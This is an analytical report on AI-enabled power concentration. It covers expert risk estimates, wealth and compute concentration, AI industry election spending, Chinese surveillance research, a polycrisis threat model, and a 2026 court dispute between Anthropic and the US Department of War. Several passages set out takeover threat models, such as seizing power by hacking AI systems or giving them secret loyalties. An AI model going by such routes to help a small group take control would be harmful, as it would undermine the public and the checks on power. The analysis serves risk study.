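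Rulers who never abused anyone could still have narrow values. *The value of moral diversity* points out that when fewer people hold power, fewer systems of value shape the future. This could prevent moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. If one party mainly wants to end factory farming and another mainly wants to settle Mars, they can back each other's projects and both get most of what they want. A ruling group that cared only about Mars would have no reason to make the deal. The essay acknowledges that moral diversity also has costs, so more of it isn't always better.

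The strongest answer to the reply is that even kind, tolerant and sincere rulers can make moral mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A Roman government with advanced AI could have been excellent by its own standards, making its citizens rich and letting them criticize the emperor, while its machines enforced slavery forever.

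In Britain, the campaign against the slave trade began largely with Quakers, who could not sit in Parliament. They and their allies formed a committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade after twenty years of petitions and pamphlets. The campaigners won because people outside the government could change what it did. We are probably making moral mistakes that we don't notice, perhaps in how we treat farm animals, and under entrenched control the people in charge would have to be the first to correct them.

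80,000 Hours grants that rulers who cared about finding out what is right could do more moral reflection than the world otherwise would, although they would draw on a narrow set of experiences. Some people even expect almost any ruler with superhuman advice and unlimited time to arrive at the right values. That assumes that rulers would want advice they might dislike, and that people who start from very different values would reach the same ones. Neither assumption seems safe when nobody can correct the result.

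The argument from moral mistakes also applies to democracies. A democracy that made its present laws impossible to change could lock in an error just as firmly as an oligarchy. This suggests that much of the harm comes from entrenchment, whoever holds power, and that the harm is worse when only a few people rule because fewer of them might notice a mistake.

How much value would be lost under a benign oligarchy depends on how much better than pleasant the future could be. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post, reports a complaint that it hardly matters whether humans or AI systems take over, because either way we lose most of the value of the future. That makes sense if the best futures are vastly better than comfortable ones, since rulers who settled for comfort would then lose nearly all of that value. But a contented democracy might settle for comfort too. The loss from concentrated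 power is only the difference between what the oligarchy and the democracy would achieve, which could be small even if both fall far short of the best futures. Someone who thinks comfort, safety and good company are most of what matters should regard a benign oligarchy as unjust but not catastrophic, and should worry mainly about whether it would stay benign.

### What 272 experts were estimating

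In a survey that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026, experts estimated an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030, or 11% with pragmatic precautions. They rated the severity of the risk 3.47 out of 5 on average.

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The rubric describes each level for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms. For democratic norms, systematic voter suppression is level three, an authoritarian takeover is level four, and global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in is level five. A takeover can therefore reach the top level without killing anyone.

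The average of 3.47 falls between the levels for voter suppression and for an authoritarian takeover. It is little help in judging the worst outcomes, because level five includes everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction. An expert who feared extinction and one who feared a very expensive financial crisis would both have put their points there. The three risks ranked above power centralization all scored 3.49, and a gap of 0.02 is too small to mean much.

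Some of the rubric's thresholds for a catastrophe are low, particularly the financial one. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. If we value a life at $10 million, close to the figure US regulators use, that loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the rubric's threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. If so, the catastrophe level includes harms that differ in size by a factor of 10,000.

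The category also combines concentrated power with the unfair distribution of benefits, and the description given to experts doesn't mention permanence. An expert could have put some points at level five for a possible dictatorship and others for an economic shock that hurt the poor, and readers can't divide the published 18% between the two.

Two other features of the study call for caution. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and just 80 of the 272 claimed it for power centralization. People who choose to study a danger may well take it more seriously than others would. The experts also put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, including toxic content, even with precautions. It seems likelier that the threshold was easy to meet, or that many experts put a few points in the top level whenever they felt unsure, than that all 24 are really that dangerous.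 The 95% confidence interval around the 18% (12.1% to 24.8%) reflects only the uncertainty in the panel's average, so it doesn't account for these problems.

The effect of precautions may be more informative than the 18% estimate, since the same experts used the same rubric to estimate risk with and without them. Precautions cut the estimate for power centralization by about two-fifths, but cut the estimate for competitive dynamics, the risk that AI races lead to unsafe systems, by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. The study described the precautions only vaguely, so experts may have had different policies in mind.

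### The chance that fewer than 25 people control the future

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in November in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works, considers a much narrower outcome. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide.

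More than half of the 23% comes from routes that include a head of government. The two most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government could see the company becoming too powerful and stop it.

The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on researchers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The second condition matters because an AI system that ignores its owner's wishes is a poor tool for ruling the world, and one that reliably obeys could serve a dictator as well as anyone else.

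To get an overall figure, we have to multiply by the chance that both conditions hold. The first two probabilities in each line below are only illustrations:

- Superintelligence 90%, alignment solved 80%: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.23 ≈ 17%
- Superintelligence 70%, alignment solved 50%: 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 8%
- Superintelligence 40%, alignment solved 25%: 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.23 ≈ 2%

The likelihood of the first condition is hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. When the same survey asked about all human occupations, the answer was a 50% chance by 2116. The questions are similar, but the first answer makes the condition look likely and the second makes it look less likely than not. Superintelligence also requires more than matching people at their jobs. But the survey dates from 2023 and AI has advanced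 very quickly since then, so 40% is probably too low.

These products leave out cases where a small group gains power even though a condition fails. The group might take over with AI well short of superintelligence, or with systems that obey it long enough for it to take control but later stop obeying. In the middle case, there is a 65% chance that at least one condition fails. If a small group still gained control in 3% of those cases, the total would rise from 8% to about 10%.

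The expert survey covers five years and includes harms much milder than control of the world, while nonplus estimates the chance of a single outcome over the century, so this 8% or 10% does not confirm the survey's 18%. The estimate is far higher than the 0.3% that 80,000 Hours gave for entrenched totalitarian rule over roughly the next century, partly because 25 people could control the future without running a totalitarian state.

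How bad a chance of rule by 25 people is depends on how much of the future's value their rule would destroy. Someone who thinks it would destroy half should treat an 8% chance of it as being as bad as a 4% chance of losing everything. Someone who expects the 25 to be fairly benign, and to waste only a twentieth, should treat it as a 0.4% chance. That person might accept the 8% estimate and still put the money into preventing pandemics.

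## Whether today's inequalities of power lead to entrenched control

If today's inequalities are an early stage of entrenched control, people who fight them are also helping to prevent a catastrophe. But two harms can involve the same kind of power without one leading to the other. For example, a landlord and a dictator both have power over people, but few people would expect a town with a greedy landlord to become a dictatorship.

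*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* warns that evidence for one step on a path to disaster doesn't automatically support the whole path. Record profits at a chip company, for example, are very weak evidence that anyone could cancel an election.

For present inequality to become entrenched control, the advantage would have to grow by itself, so that those who are ahead pull further ahead without new luck or talent. It would also have to turn into political power and resist reversal by voters, courts and rivals. Many advantages meet only one of these three conditions. Microsoft's lead in PC operating systems grew by itself in the 1990s because people wrote programs for the system that most people used, but it never gave Bill Gates control of the government.

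### Whether the advantage grows by itself

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips. A company that owns many chips can rent them out and spend the income on more, so we expect ownership to become more concentrated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

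Stead and Hobbs add that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. They write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. That share is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, because it would leave Meta and Oracle with about 4% between them.

Owning chips and leading in AI are partly separate. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, which also thinks that most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. This separation limits the power of both cloud companies and laboratories, because a cloud company could decline to renew a laboratory's contract and the laboratory could take its business elsewhere. The limit would disappear if a cloud company bought the laboratory it supplies, and it hardly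 applies to Google, which has both the chips and a leading laboratory.

Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers over the internet, shows less sign of growing concentration. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% a year after that. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) cites Synergy figures of 26%, 19% and 16% for the third quarter of 2026, which returns the combined share to its 2023 level of 61%.

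Amazon lost three percentage points that year, while SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. The market grew by 55%, so all three leaders sold much more even though their combined share fell. For now, new companies can still enter the market, at least if they are already very large, but Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

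Household wealth fits the idea of a self-reinforcing advantage better, because rising share prices benefit people who own shares, and most poor people own hardly any. According to Federal Reserve figures reported in *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026), the richest 1% of households held 22.8% of US wealth in 1989, 30.9% at the end of 2024 and 32.5% in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began. The poorer half held 2.3%. In the last eighteen months of that period, the wealth of the richest 1% grew by about 22% and that of the poorer half by about 10%.

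AI can't explain most of this, because about five-sixths of the increase since 1989 came before 2025. It may explain more of what happens next, because the Federal Reserve's figures don't yet include Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, which raised a record $81.3 billion. According to a chart that Herbst takes from the financier Steven Rattner, about 5,300 founders and employees held stakes worth $433 billion at the end of the first day's trading, an average of about $82 million each. The poorest third of American households, some 45 million of them, had a combined net worth of $432 billion, an average of less than $10,000 each.

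SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed its shares in June, making Musk the first trillionaire. Comparing his wealth with that of poor households is a little unfair, since many of them have debts that cancel out what they own. The comparison also held for only a day, because the shares fell 8.5% the next day. The listing mostly put a public price on stakes that people already held, but few earlier technologies have made so many people so rich so quickly.

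Employees in general have done less well out of the boom. According to Herbst, the average worker's hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, was 0.7% lower in September 2026 than a year earlier. Pay would probably fall if AI were replacing workers, but prices can also rise faster than wages without any automation. Workers who are paid less still have leverage as long as their employers can't operate without them.

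Wealth and chips have become more concentrated recently, while the cloud market has not. None of these trends has lasted long enough under modern AI for anyone to tell whether it reflects a self-reinforcing process or a boom.

### Whether money becomes political power

The AI industry made its first large attempt to influence an American election in 2026. It mainly used super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

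Some of the industry's money went to networks that opposed each other. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

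*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an obvious ally.

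Super PACs linked to Leading the Future did worse in November. They spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that Meta took back $25 million of its $65 million political fund before the vote.

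The industry's money may even have helped its opponents. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. By some estimates, campaigns spent $60 million on these advertisements, nearly as much as the AI super PACs spent. From 2020 to 2024, Tech Oversight found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies. The group campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so we should be careful with its view that the message wins elections.

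These results are good evidence that money from AI doesn't easily buy a seat that voters are paying attention to, but weaker evidence about its influence in general. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so there were few real tests. Super PACs can also gain influence without winning races. In 2024, the cryptocurrency industry built up a huge fund and made an example of a few opponents. Election results don't capture cases where a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid the same treatment.

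The industry could also afford to spend far more, since the $79 million is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its listing. More advertising might not have helped unpopular candidates, but money can have more influence on issues that most voters ignore. Tech Oversight points out that the House Republicans' 2025 budget gave the industry research tax breaks after years of lobbying for them. However, a tax break is far less than control of the state, and a later Congress can repeal it.

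### Police purchases and protest in China

There is better evidence that AI can strengthen people who already hold political power. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether facial recognition and autocracy support each other in China. They hypothesized that police buy the technology to prevent protests, and that these sales help AI companies develop better products, which the police can then buy. To test this, they combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the software records of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

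Beraja and colleagues first looked at what police in China bought after unrest. When a prefecture, an administrative area below the level of a province, had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Something else, such as a fast-growing local economy, might explain both increases, so the researchers then looked at unrest that depended on the weather. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affected whether a prefecture had a protest too. Police budgets don't affect the weather, so this is a cleaner test. It gave a larger estimated effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

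Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers the following year, and more of their new recruits did desk work. This is a small, early example of a state needing fewer people to keep order.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison might wrongly suggest that facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest followed when the weather favoured it, and whether that depended on how much of the technology the police already had. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras weakened it by at least half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the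 result isn't simply due to better-run local governments. The estimate of a quarter is rather imprecise, though, and only borderline statistically significant in two of the four versions of the analysis.

The companies benefited too. Two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of almost half. Some of these were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting.

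This is the clearest case of a self-reinforcing advantage, but the Communist Party had already ruled China for more than sixty years when the data begin. The study therefore shows how AI can help rulers who already answer to nobody, but not that economic inequality produces such rulers. It measured local unrest rather than the regime's survival. Beraja and colleagues don't believe China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its success in AI rests mainly on repression.

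The same researchers later studied what happens when other governments buy this technology. Their 2024 article in the Taipei Times describes a database of 1,636 facial-recognition deals between 2008 and 2021, in which China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* reports that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. The researchers found no such pattern in AI sales from the United States, or in China's exports of other advanced technologies. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions.

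The weak democracies are the most important cases here because they still had accountable government to lose. But a president who has already decided to weaken the courts may buy surveillance systems as part of the same plan, in which case the country's institutions might have declined just as far without the technology.

### How ordinary harms could reinforce one another

A single inequality may not be enough to produce entrenched control, but several harms together might be. Bales (2025) describes how this could happen in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. Bales assumes that no one dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI system is trying to take over. In this model, AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and inequality, which do much more damage together than they would separately.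 The combined damage causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Most of the work is in the claim about interaction. Bales argues that some harms make a society worse at dealing with all the others, and describes four ways this could happen:

- Inequality and unemployment cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies use up the time and money of governments, as Covid did in Britain.
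- Rich people can pay to avoid many of the harms, so they have less reason to do anything about them.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Today's inequalities of power could lead to extreme power concentration. A few companies and countries could get most of the benefits of AI, autocrats could get better surveillance and automated weapons, and a confused and divided public could fail to pass the antitrust laws that might have prevented this. Those with the most power could then use it to gain more. These harms are supposed to weaken states, which seems at odds with a dictatorship's need for a strong one. Bales suggests that a weak state could make a coup easier, and that the new rulers could then use AI to build a strong state.

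The total harm depends on how much further harm each unit of harm causes. If one unit causes another half a unit, which causes another quarter, and so on, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 units. If each unit causes nine-tenths of a unit, the total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. If each causes a whole unit or more, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. Whether the result is a bad decade or a catastrophe therefore depends mostly on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

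Harms can also provoke resistance. Bales mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, but concentrates on how things could go wrong because the aim is to show that the danger is plausible, not that it is likely. In the American elections, for example, people who were worried about data centres' effects on electricity bills, water and land voted against the centres. That resistance required elections in which votes still counted, so it might not save a country where control had become more entrenched.

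If Bales is right, work on present harms helps prevent entrenched control even when none of those harms would have led to it alone. The connection between the two priorities is real but loose. It gives funders some reason to support work on unemployment, disinformation or cybersecurity, but little help in choosing between them.

### Rivals, open models and past reversals

No AI company has an advantage today that would be very hard to reverse. Several developers compete at the frontier, and the best open-weight models are some months behind and often cheap to use. A government that fell out with its AI supplier could find another. The two super PAC networks suggest that the leading companies also disagree about how far governments should regulate them.

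Open models do less to counter a concentration of chips, because running many copies of a model takes computing power, and five companies own most of it.

Law and politics have also undone large concentrations of economic power before. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil at its peak, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 companies. This ended the monopoly, but its founder, John D. Rockefeller, became even richer as the new companies' shares rose. Two years later the United States amended its constitution to allow a federal income tax and to let voters elect senators directly. State legislatures had chosen senators until then, and some rich men had more or less bought their seats. By the 1970s the richest 1% of Americans held a much smaller share of the country's wealth than they had in the 1920s.

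This history is encouraging, but the wars may have done more than the laws to reduce inequality. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, the collapse of a state or a deadly epidemic. During the Second World War, the United States needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, and it raised the top rate of income tax to 94%. Taxing the rich heavily is much easier when everyone else is being asked to fight. A government with an automated army and automated factories would not need its people to fight or to work in the factories. Past reversals are therefore fairly good evidence about the next ten years, when states will still need their people, but poor evidence about a time when AI does most of the work.

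Economic inequality can turn into entrenched control even without AI. In 1297 the leading families of Venice, many of whom had made their money in trade, began to close the city's Great Council to newcomers. Their descendants governed for the next five hundred years. But Venice was a single city, and its rulers lost power in 1797 when Napoleon arrived with an army they couldn't defeat.

### A seizure by someone who was not ahead

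Entrenched control might instead come from someone who gained little from today's inequalities. Stead and Hobbs distinguish advantages in AI that build up gradually from those that appear instantly, when someone hacks AI systems, gives them secret loyalties, or takes control of them through policy, force or coercion. None of these methods requires great wealth, and an engineer with access to a model's training, a defence minister or a foreign intelligence service might manage one of them.

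A country's risk of a takeover can depend more on how many people would have to be corrupt or careless for it to succeed than on how income is distributed. In a country with high wages, strong unions and hardly any billionaires, a defence minister could seize power overnight if the whole army ran on one AI system and the minister secretly controlled it. A much more unequal country might be safer if its army, police and ministries used different systems under different people.

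In rough estimates by nonplus, routes involving only the head of an AI company make up about a third of the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. If today's economic inequality mattered only to those routes, removing all of it would leave about two-thirds of the danger. Removing it would probably reduce the danger by more than a third, because a president who joins forces with an AI company needs that company to be powerful already. But an autocrat whose country pulls ahead in AI gets power mainly from political office, and would have that power even if every citizen earned the same.

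This weakens one defence of the bridging claim, which is that today's inequalities are early stages of entrenched control, so the justice priority covers the path to it as well as the result. The evidence that they are early stages is strongest where rulers are already unaccountable, as in Xinjiang, and much weaker for American wealth and wages. To be concerned about a sudden seizure of power, someone with the justice priority would usually have to care about wrongs that nobody has committed yet.

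## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, went to court over who may decide how the military uses AI. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then tried to stop its agencies and contractors from dealing with the company, and two federal courts reached opposite results on whether it could.

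### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and most of the facts are undisputed. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after an 18-month review and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

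In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

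Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

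Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. His statement, read literally, would have barred a firm that caters for an army base from using Claude for its accounts.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws. He relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic a hostile party. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Five days later Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to a particular appeals court.

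### What each side wanted to protect

The government argued that decisions about war belong to elected leaders acting within the law, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses takes part of those decisions away from them. It also worried about depending on Anthropic during military operations. In January, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about how the military had used Claude. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. He also said that Anthropic had proposed, in a December meeting, that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, which a commander under missile attack would not have time to do.

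Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a more moderate case for its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he thinks that when the department depends on a supplier's technology, it must be able to demand more certainty than Anthropic was willing to give.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. It thought Claude could not yet select and attack targets reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, officials could never read every record the government may lawfully hold on hundreds of millions of people, but enough copies of an AI system might.

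Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and, before the blacklisting, had told the department that it did not object to the use its executive had asked about. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government's best argument is that nobody elected Amodei. But a government's promise to stay within the law protects people only as well as the law does, and the executive branch usually judges first what is lawful, often in secret. Anthropic's argument about weapons depends on how reliable models are. If a later model could select targets more reliably than a soldier, the company would have to drop its weapons exclusion or defend it on moral grounds.

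### What the California court decided

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation under the law at issue in her court. The order did not require the department to use Claude or prevent it from switching to another supplier by lawful means.

On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, which means that she decided them without a trial because no important facts were in dispute. She held that the government had broken the law in three ways:

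- It had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the limits of military AI, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had given the company no notice or chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process.
- It had misused the supply-chain law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

The technical evidence also went against the government. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government stopped disputing this and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to deploy it. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors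 from all business with Anthropic.

Lin rejected some of Anthropic's claims. She found that the company had not shown clearly enough that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

The District Court did not decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or whether a supplier has any right to sell on its own terms. Judge Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Hegseth could therefore have lawfully got everything he asked for by ending the contract and buying from a company that accepted his clause.

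### The second case, which Anthropic lost

Anthropic's other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during a war.

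On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas applied a broader supply-chain law, passed in 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

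Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. The majority also held that Anthropic's inability to reach deployed models didn't matter, because the military needs new versions and Anthropic trains each one. On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin about why the government had acted. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

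Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the context of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deliberate, deceptive acts. She did not think it covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority had a point about security, since a restriction can leave a commander unable to use a system at a critical moment, whatever the motive behind it. But refusing a contract clause is a poor test of whether a supplier is dangerous, because a company that had given its models a hidden loyalty would sign the clause. The designation punished a supplier that had declared its limits, and it may lead others to conceal theirs.

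On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not decided by 20 November.

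The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. The wider measures, which covered other agencies and contractors' private dealings, remain unlawful under Lin's ruling.

### Why both priorities have a stake

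Mass surveillance harms people as soon as it begins. Someone who expects the government to read their messages may avoid a protest, a lawyer or a clinic, and people who already have reason to fear the police will probably be deterred first. This harm alone is enough to make surveillance an injustice. Surveillance also helps rulers stay in power by making revolt harder, which makes it relevant to preventing catastrophe. The same surveillance database could have both effects, so a limit on building it would serve both priorities.

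Autonomous weapons matter more to the tail-risk priority, because they could replace soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Amodei made this connection in a January essay that called for firm limits on both uses to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Lin did not find that the department planned to use Claude for either purpose, so the case is evidence about who controls such decisions, not evidence of a plot.

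The dispute is fairly mixed evidence about how well checks on power work. A court blocked the government's harshest measures within a month, as it should have. Yet agencies began to obey the president's post within hours, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them frightened or confused about the consequences of dealing with it. Such quick obedience and fear would help a leader who wanted to remove checks one by one, because most suppliers have less money for lawyers than Anthropic and less reason to resist.

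### Why a contract is a weak protection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, joined four other organisations in a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But the foundation has also argued that people's privacy should not depend on private contracts. The facts of this case strongly support that argument.

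The Americans whom Anthropic's terms protected had no part in writing them and could not have enforced them, because they were not parties to the contract. Anthropic could hardly have enforced them either, because it can't see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing the terms in the department's systems. The terms did not restrict surveillance of foreigners. A company can also drop its restrictions, as Anthropic did with most of its others during the negotiations.

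One company's refusal also doesn't stop the government, which needs only one supplier to agree. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break, with safeguards that Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If five companies could do the work and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be only about 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

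A complete victory for either side would therefore leave the decision with very few people. If the department wins, the president and the secretary of war decide how the AI is used, within their own reading of the law. If Anthropic had got its way, a handful of executives would have decided which uses to forbid and when to make exceptions. Either way, everyone else would depend on the good judgement of people they can't direct, and republican philosophers object to this kind of dependence as domination.

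The two outcomes aren't equally dangerous, though. Voters can replace a president but not Amodei, which counts in the government's favour. But Anthropic can't arrest anybody, and in 2026 the department can find another supplier, so Anthropic's veto is weaker than the government's power for now. That would change if one company had the only model good enough to defend the country.

### What legislators could have changed

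Congress decides what Hegseth's "all lawful uses" clause covers. If it had banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the clause would have excluded that use, and Anthropic could have accepted that part of the deal. The ban would also have applied to OpenAI, every other supplier and the next president, and it could have let people who were spied on sue. A similar limit on autonomous weapons would have resolved most of the remaining dispute.

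The wording of the existing laws also mattered a great deal. For the same conduct, Anthropic won under a law about "an adversary" and lost under one about "any person". If Congress had used the narrower definition in 2018, the D.C. Circuit might well have ruled for Anthropic. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that even the broader law should not have covered this case, because the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

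But a statute needs someone to enforce it. The narrower law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed none, and Congress did not ask for more. Lin enforced the requirement only because Anthropic knew what had happened to it and could afford to sue. A person under secret surveillance may never find out about it, and so may never sue.

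Legislators could also have sided with the government by requiring every military supplier to accept all lawful uses. That would have given Hegseth's demand the democratic authority it lacked, but the executive would have been just as free to watch people. A law that settles who may decide protects people from concentrated power only if it also limits what the decision-maker can do.

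## Whether a shared harm gives both sides the same priorities

Suppose two funders agree that AI-enabled power concentration would be both an injustice and a catastrophe. One prioritizes justice and the other prioritizes reducing tail risks, and both think they have strong reason to prevent it. They could still fund quite different projects, because each has other harms to worry about and a project that is good by both standards may not be the best by either.

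### What the bridging claim leaves out

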